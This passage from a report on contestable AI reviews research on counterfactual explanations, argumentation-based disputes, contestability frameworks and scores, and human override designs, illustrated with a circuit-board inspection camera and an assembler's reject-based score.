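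Contestability differs from recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have led to an interview. Recourse accepts the past decision as sound and looks to a future one, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that the past decision was wrong. The decision-maker also has more to lose from contestation. An employer loses nothing by recommending an internship, but may lose trust or face a lawsuit if the applicant finds a mistake.

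The assembler's counterfactual, that his score would have stayed above the threshold with four fewer rejects, gives him recourse because he can try to cause fewer rejects next week. It gives him no reason to think this week's count was wrong.

The counterfactuals useful for recourse are rarely the ones useful for contesting a decision. Recourse requires features that a person can change, whereas the most useful counterfactuals for contesting often involve features that should not count, such as race or age. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs with employers whose software took account of a personality test. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has part of a case, but he must also show that his illness caused the low result and that it had little to do with the work. By contrast, "If you had been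 white, you would have been offered an interview" might be sufficient to contest the decision without further evidence.

But the decision maker usually chooses which counterfactual to disclose. An employer could truthfully tell Behm that a PhD would have got him the job. Checking for inadmissible features takes many tests because they must also be tested in combination. A model might reject a Black woman, and also a white woman and a Black man with the same record, yet accept a white man. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,023 combinations to test.

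Counterfactuals are even less suited to revealing other mistakes. In one of the paper's invented cases, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only because he knows enough medicine to see that the pattern does not apply to him. In another case, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has an outdated figure for the applicant's debts. The right counterfactual might reveal the error, but the bank could more easily show her the record and ask if it is correct.

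Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people test several counterfactuals of their own on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the statistics. This is close to what-if access, which Freiesleben and colleagues reached from a different starting point. Both papers limit the number of queries because unlimited queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it, but each refused query also makes it harder to find a mistake. Huang and Grote leave open how much harm is tolerable.

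### Explanation and justification

If a bank tells a loan applicant that it turned them down because of their age, it has explained the decision but has not shown that it may use age in this way. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bank owes the applicant a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is acceptable under the rules that apply to it. For example, the bank might have a policy that borrowers must be adults and must finish repaying before they retire. The applicant can then dispute whether the policy is lawful or whether it covers this loan.

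Similarly, "the model gave this board 0.71, mostly because of tilt" explains a rejection. "The work standard allows three degrees of tilt, and this connector has five" would justify it, even if the model had rejected the board for some other reason. The inspector can check both the limit and the connector's tilt without knowing anything about the model.

Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the case for deploying a model at all, which experts make with evidence about its whole track record. A model with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular board, so the inspector needs a justification in Dignum and colleagues' sense instead.

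*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives explanations a larger role. It distinguishes objections to an output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model as a whole. A person can object to an output without any explanation, but has to see the reasoning to object to it. In the paper's example, a loan model counts applicants as continuously employed only if they have taken no career breaks. A list of important features would tell a rejected mother that career breaks mattered. The rule itself would show her that the model treats parental leave as a gap in employment, which would give her far better grounds to object. The paper considers ordinary counterfactuals too shallow for this, and criticises the practice of giving people only one, with no chance to follow it up.

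In their account, an explanation is only one of four things a contestable system needs. The person must also be able to offer grounds, the system must be able to change in response, and the two must have a way to exchange arguments.

### A dispute over one board

Both papers propose computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a graph. Each node is an argument, and an arrow from one node to another means the first attacks the second. Software can then work out which arguments survive.

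In Dignum and colleagues' version, two sides take turns. They may simply suppose something, derive it from other claims, or appeal to an observation. Suppositions are the weakest arguments and observations the strongest. Suppose a process engineer defends the camera's rejection of a board, and the inspector contests it:

| Argument | Put forward by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. The board should be rejected | Engineer | |
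| B. The board should pass | Inspector | A |
| C. The connector tilts by five degrees in the image, and the limit is three | Engineer | B |
| D. A gauge reads one degree, and the image shows a reflection | Inspector | C |

An argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls. Nothing attacks D, so D stands and C falls. C was the only argument attacking B, so B stands, A falls, and the board passes. D doesn't refer to the decision, but it defends B by defeating C.

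The engineer might reply with a fifth argument, E, that the gauge has missed its calibration. E attacks D and reverses every result, so D is defeated, C is accepted, B is defeated and the board stays rejected. If the inspector can produce a reading from a calibrated gauge, the results reverse again. The dispute ends when one side has no adequate reply. The graph shows that nobody disputes the three-degree limit and that the outcome depends on one measurement. But it yields a result only because both sides accept that a working gauge is more reliable than a camera, and the software cannot establish that.

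Weighted graphs make such judgements explicit. As Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, each argument begins with an initial strength, which the attacks and supports around it turn into a final strength. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, also put a weight on each arrow. Under one of the standard methods they use, an argument with initial strength b and a single attacker of strength s, joined by an arrow of weight w, ends up with

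b × (1 − w × s)

Suppose "reject" begins at the camera's score of 0.71 and the gauge reading has a strength of 0.9. If the reading counts against "reject" with a weight of 0.2, "reject" falls to 0.58, still above the cut-off of 0.50. A weight of about 0.33 brings it down to 0.50. Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding weights that give an argument a desired strength. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights that most affect that strength, and it worked well on artificial graphs that imitated recommender systems and neural networks.

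With this calculation, the inspector can find how much weight the gauge would need for her challenge to succeed. It does not show that the gauge should have that weight, and an engineer could use the same algorithm to find a weight that keeps the board rejected. Like a counterfactual explanation, the calculation identifies a change that would alter the result but gives no reason to make it.

If the two sides agree on a new weight, it can also apply to later boards. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls a method locally contestable if a user can correct one case, and globally contestable if the correction can persist and improve decisions about others. The inspector's ordinary override is local. A global correction would save her from having to make the same argument again, but a mistaken one would affect every later board.

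These proposals are at an early stage. Leofante and colleagues expect a complete system to require considerable engineering, though they cite earlier work that applied argumentation to scheduling. Dignum and colleagues point to a prototype arbitrator. Neither paper tests whether using a graph helps people with a grievance.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement about counterfactuals comes from judging them by different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that should reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote want evidence that should start a review, so a strange counterfactual may fail the first standard but meet the second.

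Huang and Grote differ more deeply from Freiesleben and colleagues over discrimination. Suppose a lender's model uses race and predicts accurately. Judged by the lender's own aims, its decisions may be normatively and epistemically correct, in which case the four levels give a rejected borrower no grounds to contest them. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest such decisions on ethical grounds but leave those grounds aside. Huang and Grote hold that a counterfactual about race may be the best evidence for contesting such a decision.

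The two papers also assume different relationships between the decision maker and the person contesting the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues assume both sides want the correct decision, which fits the inspector and her factory fairly well, since neither gains from scrapping a good board. Huang and Grote expect the decision maker to resist, which is closer to the assembler's position if his employer would have to pay a bonus or admit that months of scores were wrong.

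The papers also disagree about whether a wrong input is a ground for contesting a decision. Leofante and colleagues set aside disputes about particular input values as trivial, because correcting a value does not require changing the model. The other three papers all treat wrong inputs as a proper ground. They seem right for factories, where dirty sensors and reflected light can cause wrong readings, and a person at the machine may be able to prove the error in a minute.

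### Measuring the part again

The theory mostly concerns decisions whose correctness nobody can check at the time. A bank cannot know today whether a borrower will repay in five years, so Freiesleben and colleagues regard overruling evidence as often the closest anyone can get to normative contestability. By contrast, an inspector can still examine a rejected circuit board under a microscope, gauge its connector or run an electrical test, and so learn its true condition, y, or something very close to it. If the board is sound, the rejection was wrong, regardless of the model's reasons or how many other models would have agreed with it.

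This has limits because some tests destroy the part and instruments have their own errors. Once a technician has replaced a bearing, nobody can learn whether it would have failed. Challenges will also concentrate on rejected boards, because nobody at the station will object when the camera passes a defective one.

The assumption that the decision subject is a layperson also fails for the inspector, who knows far more about solder joints than most borrowers know about credit risk. Her expertise helps because she can recognise a reflection and knows which measurement would settle the matter. It does not raise a counterfactual explanation above the lower two levels, because the theorems about intuition already assume that the intuition is correct. The assembler may know just as much about boards and still need help with the statistics behind his score.

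The decisions are not fully automated either. Huang and Grote assume full automation for simplicity and warn that contesting a decision becomes harder when a person has the final say, since that person may correct a bad recommendation or misuse a good one. Here, the inspector decides what happens to a board the camera diverts, and the supervisor decides what to do about the score a program calculates for the assembler. To contest a lost bonus, the assembler would need to know both how the program calculated the score and how much the supervisor relied on it.

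Measuring again helps the assembler only in part. If the factory kept the inspector's results, he can show that some of the rejected boards were sound and have them removed from the count. But no gauge measures how carefully he works. Huang and Grote mention a health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were, and the count of rejects is similarly a proxy for skill. Even an accurate count could reflect badly made connectors or a worn placement machine. He would then have to contest the use of the count as a measure of his work, and for that he needs the factory's justification for using it.

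## Use of the idea outside healthcare

The assembler needs somebody in the factory who has to hear his objection to the use of the reject count as a measure of his work, and who can act on it. Ploug and Holm's thirteen items mostly concern the information he would bring to that hearing. Researchers who have applied contestability to policing, lending and public services pay more attention to the hearing itself, though most start from a broader idea of contestability than Ploug and Holm's.

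### Effective contestability and the broader idea

*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) applies Ploug and Holm's four dimensions to software that extracts facts from police reports. It combines the dimensions with a design framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, who say a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, not just after it has made a decision.

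*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) also uses the broader idea. Its main case study is a system that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays, yet it does not draw on Ploug and Holm.

None of this work concerns factories, so it offers no precedent for effective contestability in production. The list of requirements was made for healthcare, so each one needs a new argument before a factory applies it to a circuit-board line.

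### Who may contest what

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a 2021 account by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues. According to that account, before an organisation can offer people a way to object, it has to decide what can be contested, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows.

Their model of the procedure then has six steps:

1. The system makes a decision.
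2. The person learns of the decision.
3. The person learns that they can contest it.
4. The person receives an explanation.
5. The person has a way to lodge a challenge.
6. The challenge starts a review.

The order of the steps shows where a challenge can fail. If the assembler does not know that his score exists, he never gets past the first step, and a better explanation at the fourth would not help him.

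The right to contest a decision can also be defined in more or less detail. Kaminski and Urban, legal scholars discussed in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, distinguish a rule, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance, from a standard, which only states that people may contest and leaves the details to others. They also separate procedural rights, which give people a way to complain, from substantive rights, which set out grounds on which a complaint can succeed. A factory might promise the assembler an answer within five days, but without an agreed ground, such as "false calls do not count", his supervisor could answer on time and refuse every request.

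### Five features and six practices

Alfrink and colleagues built their framework from a literature review. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design and a word for dispute. They discarded papers in which "contest" meant a competition, kept those that described something a designer could act on, and followed citations in both directions to find more. They then collected the passages that described a working part of contestability, grouped similar ones, and used diagrams to link the groups to the people involved and to stages in a system's life.

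This gave them five features that a system should have:

| Feature | Who uses or provides it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Developers | Limits on what the system can do alone, such as a second system that checks decisions and refers disagreements to a person |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | People in charge of the system, sometimes decision subjects | Ways to correct or override a decision, or to add missing context |
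| Explanations of system behaviour | Mainly decision subjects | How the system reached the decision, and why the organisation considers it a good one |
| Human review and intervention requests | Decision subjects and people acting for them | A channel for disputes, an exchange of arguments, and a reviewer who can change the decision |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and outsiders | Documents on the whole system, including its performance, its development and the role of its human decision makers |

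The six practices are mainly the developers' responsibility:

| Practice | When | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante safeguards | While defining the purpose | Anticipating harm and making contestability a condition for accepting the system |
| Agonistic approaches to development | From purpose to training data | Continuing argument with affected people over how the system should represent them |
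| Quality assurance during development | Building and testing | Testing for bias, collecting feedback, and leaving time to act on it |
| Quality assurance after deployment | Operation | Monitoring results and using corrections and appeals to improve the system |
| Risk mitigation | Throughout | Teaching people how the system works and where it is weak |
| Third-party oversight | Throughout | Inspection by outsiders, who may see material that the company keeps secret |

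"Agonistic" here means that the designers treat disagreement as legitimate and do not try to eliminate it through consensus. Stakeholders need only agree on how to settle their disputes.

Most of Ploug and Holm's items belong under explanations or tools for scrutiny in Alfrink and colleagues' framework, which adds more about the review. A reviewer needs both the authority to change the decision and more information than the system supplied. A supervisor who sees only the assembler's score would not have that information. Alfrink and colleagues also want organisations to compare decisions made with and without human control, to guard against reviewers' own biases.

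The framework also allows groups to contest decisions. Ordinary appeals treat each case separately, which can hide a shared problem. If the camera misreads one type of connector, every assembler who places it will get false rejects, and each may blame themselves. Publishing appeals would let the assemblers compare cases, and a representative could raise the problem for all of them.

The evidence behind the framework is limited. It draws on a small sample of papers, many of whose proposals had not been tried in practice, and Alfrink and colleagues left testing the framework to later work. They also assumed that people have time to intervene, and they doubted that the framework would cover cases such as shared control of a self-driving vehicle. On a production line, it therefore suits decisions about a worker's score or a maintenance order much better than decisions about conveyor speed.

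The researchers expected the framework to work well in local government, where they had done much of their work. Cities have a duty of care towards their citizens, who have at least nominal democratic control over them. Assembly workers have no such control over their plant managers, so a company may need some other reason to take the same practices seriously.

### Police reports

Maoro and Geierhos tested how far these requirements could guide a working prototype. They collected 405,560 reports that German police forces had published online and labelled about 750 of them by hand. In their software, one language model first classifies the type of crime in each report, such as drugs or weapons. A second then marks phrases that refer to things such as people, places and objects. A third identifies how pairs of phrases are related, for example which person was at which place. The software then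 adds map locations and dates and draws the result as a graph.

An investigator can correct the output at every step. If she removes a phrase that the second model marked by mistake, the software saves a new version, and she can request new predictions of the relationships and check those too. Early errors carry into later steps, so a person who could edit only the final graph would have to fix each resulting error separately.

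The performance figures show how much checking the investigator would have to do. The model's F1 score for relationships, averaged over all classifications, is 0.96. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. But most pairs of phrases have no relationship, and the model recognises those easily. For links between a person or organisation and a place or time, 44% of the links it proposed were wrong, and it missed 46% of the real ones. The 0.96 would satisfy Ploug and Holm's item on performance, but an investigator trying to establish who was where needs the error rates for these links.

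Maoro and Geierhos adapted the requirements in three main ways. First, they left out explanations of individual predictions, which Ploug and Holm's eighth item would require. The software makes thousands of predictions for each report, and they argue that explaining them all would be slow, costly and overwhelming. The investigator sees colour-coded phrases and confidence scores instead. This seems reasonable for a marked phrase, because she can read the sentence and judge it herself, much as the inspector can examine a board.

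Second, investigators do not have to justify their corrections. This keeps the work quick, but a later reviewer would see that somebody had deleted a link but not why. Rožanec and colleagues, by contrast, recommended recording planners' reasons for adjusting demand forecasts. Planners make far fewer adjustments than investigators make label corrections, so each choice may suit its setting.

The third adaptation is harder to accept. Maoro and Geierhos set low requirements for decision subjects because the software only labels text, and an investigator decides what to do with the labels. A suspect would therefore contest the investigator's decision, not the software's. Their position is supported for the prototype by the fact that the reports contain no names and nothing passes automatically into an investigation. In regular use, however, a wrong link could help direct suspicion at someone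 who never learns that the software proposed it. A factory could similarly say that the camera judges only boards, although the rejections end up in the assembler's score.

The prototype shows that developers can build correction into each stage of such a system. There was no user study and nobody outside the research team took part, so the work did not test whether investigators would notice the errors or whether suspects would be better protected.

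### Scoring contestability

Moreira and colleagues propose measuring contestability with a Contestability Assessment Scale. They reviewed 92 papers, using a language model to help extract definitions and criteria, and arrived at more than twenty criteria in four dimensions. The human-centred criteria include accessible channels and help from advocates, and the technical criteria include logs and overrides. The legal criteria include protection from retaliation, and the organisational criteria include assigned responsibility and learning from past challenges.

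The scale condenses these criteria into eight properties. An assessor gives each property p a number of points s, divides by the maximum for that property, and multiplies by a weight λ. The weights add up to 1, so the total lies between 0 and 1:

CAS = Σ λₚ × sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ

Their main example is a hospital system that labels chest X-rays as "disease" or "no disease" and highlights the important parts of the image.

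| Property | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 1 of 2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 6 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 1 of 1 | 0.12 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 1 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 25 of 50 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
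| Total | | 1.00 | 0.551 |

Openness measures whether nobody, only experts, or a broad range of people can object. Ease of contestation counts ten practical provisions, such as deadlines, free access and a guarantee against retaliation. Traceability covers logs, adaptivity covers whether challenges change the system, and explanation quality comes from users' ratings of ten statements.

In this hospital, clinicians can challenge a result but patients have no formal appeal, yet the system still scores above one half. A system that gave nobody a way to appeal would lose only the 0.12 for openness and the 0.07 for ease, so it could still score 0.81 with a transparent model, good logs and outside audits. This might happen in a factory. The assembler's score comes from counting rejects, which is simple addition, so if an assessor treated the counting program as the system, it could get the full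 0.30 for explainability even though the assembler had nobody to appeal to.

In a second example, a bank's software refuses loans and gives brief reasons, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. Applicants can appeal online to a separate internal team, though the review often takes more than 30 days. Moreira and colleagues give the bank a total of 0.44, although its listed contributions add up to 0.513. Either figure places the bank below the hospital, even though only the bank allows appeals. Both get full marks for safeguards, even though the hospital's are described as minimal and the bank does not guarantee that appealing will have no bad consequences.

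The same weakness appears in the recommended improvements. One package for the hospital includes a formal appeals process and raises the total from 0.551 to 0.622, mostly through learning from feedback. Openness stays at one point, and ease of contestation adds only 0.021. An administrator who wanted a higher total would gain more by replacing the model with a transparent one, which adds 0.15, than by letting patients appeal.

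Moreira and colleagues allow others to change the weights but want explainability to keep the largest weight. Their formal definition of a contestable system is stricter than the scale because it requires every stakeholder to have at least one decision that a challenge could correct, or that could lead to a change in the system. On a natural reading, the hospital fails this definition because its patients cannot make a challenge. A factory that used the scale could avoid the problem by first checking that each affected group has a route to review, and calculating a total only if every group does.

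The scale is still useful as a checklist, since the eight separate scores show where the hospital is weak. But Moreira and colleagues concede that the assessments are subjective, and the hospital and the bank are unnamed illustrations. There is no test of whether systems with higher totals correct more wrong decisions.

The paper also bases the required safeguards on how heavily a task relies on AI and how much contestability it needs. It puts automated scheduling tools in the lowest category for both, arguing that individual decisions matter little. That may be true of a meeting calendar, but a factory scheduler that moves a worker to a night shift has a much larger effect. The type of software is therefore a poor guide to how much protection people need.

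### The organisational critique

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* criticizes such frameworks for focusing on the features and life cycle of a single system. Drawing on social theory, it treats contestation as something people do together, which requires skills, shared rules and a purpose, none of which a company provides just by installing an appeal button.

People's purposes may also conflict. A designer usually welcomes objections that make the system more accurate or acceptable. Someone else may object to having a machine judge people at all, because important parts of a person cannot be calculated. Better data would satisfy the first objection but not the second. According to the article, designers who cannot make a project contestable are unlikely to seriously consider abandoning it, because they would see that as failure. Affected people and the organisation buying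 the system may see abandoning it as the best option.

For this reason, the article argues that people should be able to contest the decision to buy AI. This is difficult because buyers may lack the expertise to examine a product, suppliers may withhold information about training data or refuse independent tests on grounds of confidentiality, and outsiders often have no clear way to challenge a purchase. By the time the assembler receives his first score, his employer may already have signed a contract that gives it no right to the information he needs.

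Building the ability to contest decisions also takes an organisation many years and many systems. The article's example is guidance for police forces from Interpol and a United Nations crime research institute, which includes a 24-question risk questionnaire. Two of the questions cover the harm likely to result if users or affected people cannot challenge a system's outputs, and a third covers poor access to redress. According to the article, much work remains to get from asking such questions to acting on the answers.

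Employees express some criticism outside official channels, through workarounds, informal complaints or whistleblowing. Formal procedures define who may speak, to whom and about what, so they can exclude the objection that matters most. For instance, a form for disputing rejected boards might have no space for "this count should not affect my pay". The article also describes a role for auditors from research organisations and civil society, who can question the standards that internal auditors only apply.

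Much of this is compatible with the work of Alfrink and colleagues, who include outside oversight, training and early participation among their practices. The article acknowledges this and differs from them mainly on who should be at the centre. In the design frameworks, developers decide when to involve others, but the article points out that senior managers, compliance officers, standards bodies and cloud providers may have more influence over a system than its developers do.

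The article's evidence comes mainly from research projects its authors took part in, especially one on AI for German police intelligence in which ethicists and lawyers made up a third of the consortium. The authors observed that developers took ethical values seriously but often wanted to focus on those covered by legislation. This gives some support to the worry that formal rules narrow the discussion. However, the article reports no cases in which a strong culture of contestation led to better decisions, and it calls for research on what people do when they challenge deployed systems.

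Culture is also a weak substitute for procedure when power is unequal. An assembler with a sympathetic supervisor may get his score corrected informally, while a colleague on the next shift does not. A written right to review protects both of them if people are willing to use it. The critique is most convincing when it explains why they might be unwilling.

### What recurs and what depends on the field

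Lyons and colleagues' questions make the three applied examples easier to compare:

| | X-ray system | Loan system | Police-report prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contest? | Clinicians | Applicants | Investigators |
| What can they contest? | A diagnosis, after the system has made it | A loan decision, after the system has made it | Every label and link |
| Who reviews the challenge? | Staff, through an escalation route | A separate internal team | Nobody, since the correction takes effect directly |
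| Do challenges improve the model? | Not systematically | Not systematically | Logs would make this possible |

Researchers across the fields agree that people need to know about a decision, understand it well enough to object, and have a channel for objecting. They also agree that the objection must be able to change something and that the organisation should keep records. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* adds that the burden of proving a decision fair should fall on the system's operator. These elements do not depend on what the software decides, so they are the best candidates for transfer to a factory.

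How people challenge a decision varies much more. An investigator can correct a label herself, as the inspector can with a board, but a loan applicant, like the assembler, needs a reviewer.

Time, secrecy and dependence also differ between fields. Moreira and colleagues note that nobody can challenge a system in real time if it acts faster than people can react, which leaves only safeguards beforehand and review afterwards. A police force may have reasons to hide its methods from suspects, while a factory's reasons for secrecy are more likely to be commercial. A loan applicant can try another bank after a refusal, but the assembler has to keep working for the people whose decision he contests. Protection from retaliation is one of ten points under the scale's "ease of contestation", but it may determine whether he uses any of the others.

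## Requirements for explanation, override and review in a factory

An assembler who is willing to object also needs to know what he is objecting to. Ploug and Holm listed what patients need to know to object. The second and third columns below are this report's own adaptation of that list to the circuit-board line, and no plant has tried it.

| Ploug and Holm's requirement | On the circuit-board line | What changes or is missing |
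|---|---|---|
| 1. Types of personal data | Camera images and solder measurements, and for the score, rejects per station and shift | Mostly sensor data, which become personal once a program links them to a shift |
| 2. Sources of the data | Which camera took the image, its settings and its last calibration | The calibration date replaces the age of a medical record |
| 3. Training data | Which board layouts the photographs showed, and how many boards were defective | Carries over |
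| 4. Who labelled the data | The inspectors or engineers who marked boards as good or bad, and the work standard they used | Carries over |
| 5. Tests for bias | Error rates by layout, component supplier, line and shift | Begins as unequal treatment of parts, and the score turns it into unequal treatment of people |
| 6. Performance | False calls and slips, given separately for this product | Carries over, but a single accuracy figure hides the difference |
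| 7. Tests behind the figures | Which boards the testers used, and how they checked the boards that passed | Carries over |
| 8. Key inputs | Connector tilt and solder height, or a heat map | Carries over, but people also need the permitted tolerance |
| 9. Alternatives and probabilities | Other possible defects, or for process control, other set points | A pass-or-fail model has only one alternative |
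| 10. Conditions for reconsideration | A new gauge reading, or a failed calibration | Needs a deadline, such as the emptying of the scrap bin or the payroll date |
| 11. The AI system's part | Whether the camera's result only diverts the board or also feeds the score and the schedule | Has to cover every later use of the result |
| 12. People's part | The inspector's check, the engineer's choice of cut-off, the supervisor's use of the score | Has to show whether the inspector's result reached the count |
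| 13. Who is responsible | Named people for the board, the cut-off, the model and the score | One name is rarely enough, and a supplier may control the model |

The first two items change most, because an image of a connector describes a product rather than a person, and the danger is more a bad sensor than an outdated medical record. *MLOps for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2024) lists poor calibration, drift, physical damage and firmware updates as reasons factory data may be unreliable. It adds that a replacement camera can make the same product look different, and that a model trained on one sensor's data often works badly with another's. Telling an inspector that somebody changed the camera on Tuesday would therefore help her find the problem more than a list of data types would.

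Wherever software measures people, bias has the same meaning as in medicine. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) describes a study that used wearable sensors to predict fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers. Models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. If a scheduler used such predictions to assign work, workers would need item 5 for the same reason patients do. One test Ploug and Holm suggest is to compare the system with clinicians or with an older system. The camera could be tested in a similar way, by having inspectors grade a batch of boards without seeing the camera's results.

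The eighth item is technically feasible. *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) applies heat maps and related methods to models that detect casting defects, flaws in metal surfaces and abnormal machine sounds. It reports that the explanations matched physically plausible signs of the faults. The study did not test the explanations with operators, so whether they would help an inspector judge boards better is unknown.

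Besides supplying the thirteen items, a factory has to give people time to object, authority to act and protection from blame. It also has to record each challenge and have a way to correct the system when a challenge is upheld.

### Time to object

A person can override a decision only if they finish before it becomes irreversible. With the clock starting when the system decides, the condition is

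t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(irreversible)

Suppose software slows the belt through the soldering oven, and the heat will damage the first components four minutes later. The operator takes 30 seconds to notice the change, 60 to work out that it is wrong and 10 to restore the old speed, which leaves 140 seconds to spare. If the screen gives her an explanation that takes four minutes to read, she acts too late. A fuller explanation can therefore prevent a timely override. The operator first needs to know only what changed, by how much and how to undo it. The rest of the explanation can wait for a review.

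Noticing a problem is often the slowest part of contesting an automated decision. On the chocolate lines described earlier, trouble in one machine takes a long time to reach another. An operator who waits for visible damage will always be late, so the system has to alert her when it changes a setting.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, applies similar reasoning to alarms at major-hazard sites. It asks for alarm settings that leave the operator time to assess the situation and act. Each alarm should identify the condition, the plant affected and the action required, and alarms should not arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Sites should also monitor response times, which would let a factory measure the left side of the inequality.

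Operators can respond wrongly even when they have enough time. When a safety function in a well-designed system depends on an operator, HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. Disputing a conveyor speed is a different task, but it would still be optimistic for a designer to assume that the operator will always catch the mistake.

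The factory can also change the right side of the inequality by delaying a decision's effects. It could keep rejected boards in a bin until the end of the shift, or wait a week before a new score affects anyone's pay. These measures take up space or slow things down. At the electronics manufacturer that Faubel and colleagues describe, products leave for packaging and dispatch immediately after passing the camera inspection, so nobody has time to contest a pass. If a factory cannot accept a delay in such a decision, it should not count human override as a protection.

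### Authority and blame

Guillen and Teodoro (2022), writing about trustworthy AI in manufacturing, say that operators need the skills to challenge a system's outputs and the authority to control it. That authority has to match the problem. The inspector can pass a single board, but if a reflection spoils every image, she needs somebody who can move the camera, and perhaps the right to stop the line until they arrive. The assembler's reviewer must be able to edit his score, since the assembler should not be able to do so himself.

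*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the people who received complaints lacked this power. Applicants for the Apple Card complained that its software gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. Apple's representatives could not examine the system, which Goldman Sachs had supplied, so they could only reply that an algorithm had decided. Applicants had to wait six months before appealing. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the handling of appeals. A factory supervisor could be in the same position if the purchase contract lets only the supplier examine the inspection model.

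Methnani and colleagues believe that clear roles and access to information might have made the investigation unnecessary. That is plausible, but they applied their proposal to the case afterwards and did not test it.

Authority also exposes people to blame. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) reports the criticism that a human overseer may serve as a scapegoat for the company. If the inspector releases a board that later fails, her name is on the release, whereas if she lets a false call stand, the factory loses a good board but probably nobody will ask her about it. Her safest course is to agree with the camera every time, which would leave the override unused.

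A factory can reduce this pressure by judging an override by the work standard and what the inspector could know at the time, not by how the board turned out. Supervisors would also have to see both the good boards she saved and the defective ones she let through. The rule need not protect an inspector who ignores a clear gauge reading. The assembler needs a different protection, which is review by someone who did not produce the score and does not set his shifts.

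Salgado-Criado also questions whether the overseer has to be human. He would choose between people and software by comparing their speed, reliability, cost and precision, and he expects a combination to work best in many cases. This makes sense for catching bad readings, where a program that compares two cameras may well outperform a tired inspector. But this approach would not help an assembler who objects to having reject counts used to decide his pay, because he is disputing a management policy.

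### Veto, takeover, rollback and fallback

Alfrink and colleagues ask for ways to correct or override decisions, but designers still have to decide when a person steps in and what happens next. Methnani and colleagues treat this as a matter of variable autonomy, where how much a system does on its own can change while it runs, from full automation to full manual control. Designers also choose which powers can change, who may change them, whether the change is gradual or in steps, and whether it happens before a problem or in response to one. On the circuit-board line, the camera might be allowed to divert boards but not to scrap them. After a run of false calls, the inspector or the software could restrict it further.

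With **veto before action**, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to respond. For example, a planner might receive a proposal on Tuesday to replace a bearing on Saturday. The designer has to choose what happens if she never replies, since Methnani and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee a human response. Cancelling the work may let the bearing fail, while going ahead may take up a technician's weekend for a job the planner was too ill to review. The default should usually be the outcome that is easier to reverse. Vetoes suit infrequent decisions, because a person who has to approve every one becomes a bottleneck.

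An operator who takes over a running process needs to know its current state, but people who mostly watch automation tend to lose both awareness and skill. Taking over must also suspend any software that would reverse her changes. For example, an optimiser that recalculates the belt speed every ten seconds would otherwise undo her correction at the next recalculation. Her screen should show who or what has control and what will return control to the software.

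In a **rollback**, somebody restores an earlier setting, schedule or model. This works only if the factory has stored the earlier state and that state still suits the job, since last week's oven temperature may be wrong for today's board. A rollback also leaves later consequences in place. If false rejects caused the scheduler to move a job and two people to another line, correcting the rejects will not move them back, because the scheduler needs a separate signal to recalculate the schedule.

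In **fallback mode**, the line continues with a simpler arrangement, such as fixed settings or manual inspection. Faubel and colleagues suggest keeping a backup model to use until engineers have trained a better one. The backup performs worse but is more robust, for instance because it needs fewer inputs. They also observe that users will ignore or switch off a model that gives wrong outputs, which they regard as the good case because the wrong outputs could otherwise lead to lost production or an unsafe state. Operators who abandon a model are better off with a planned alternative than an improvised one.

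All four arrangements mainly serve the people who run the equipment. From a survey with a core of 39 papers, Pereira and colleagues conclude that workers almost never take part in the adaptive decisions that affect their tasks and workloads. The survey mentions a controller that adjusts workflows in real time and allows human override, but the controller responds only to the state of machines and workpieces. The survey did not cover proprietary systems, so some companies may have gone further.

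### Safety functions and bypasses

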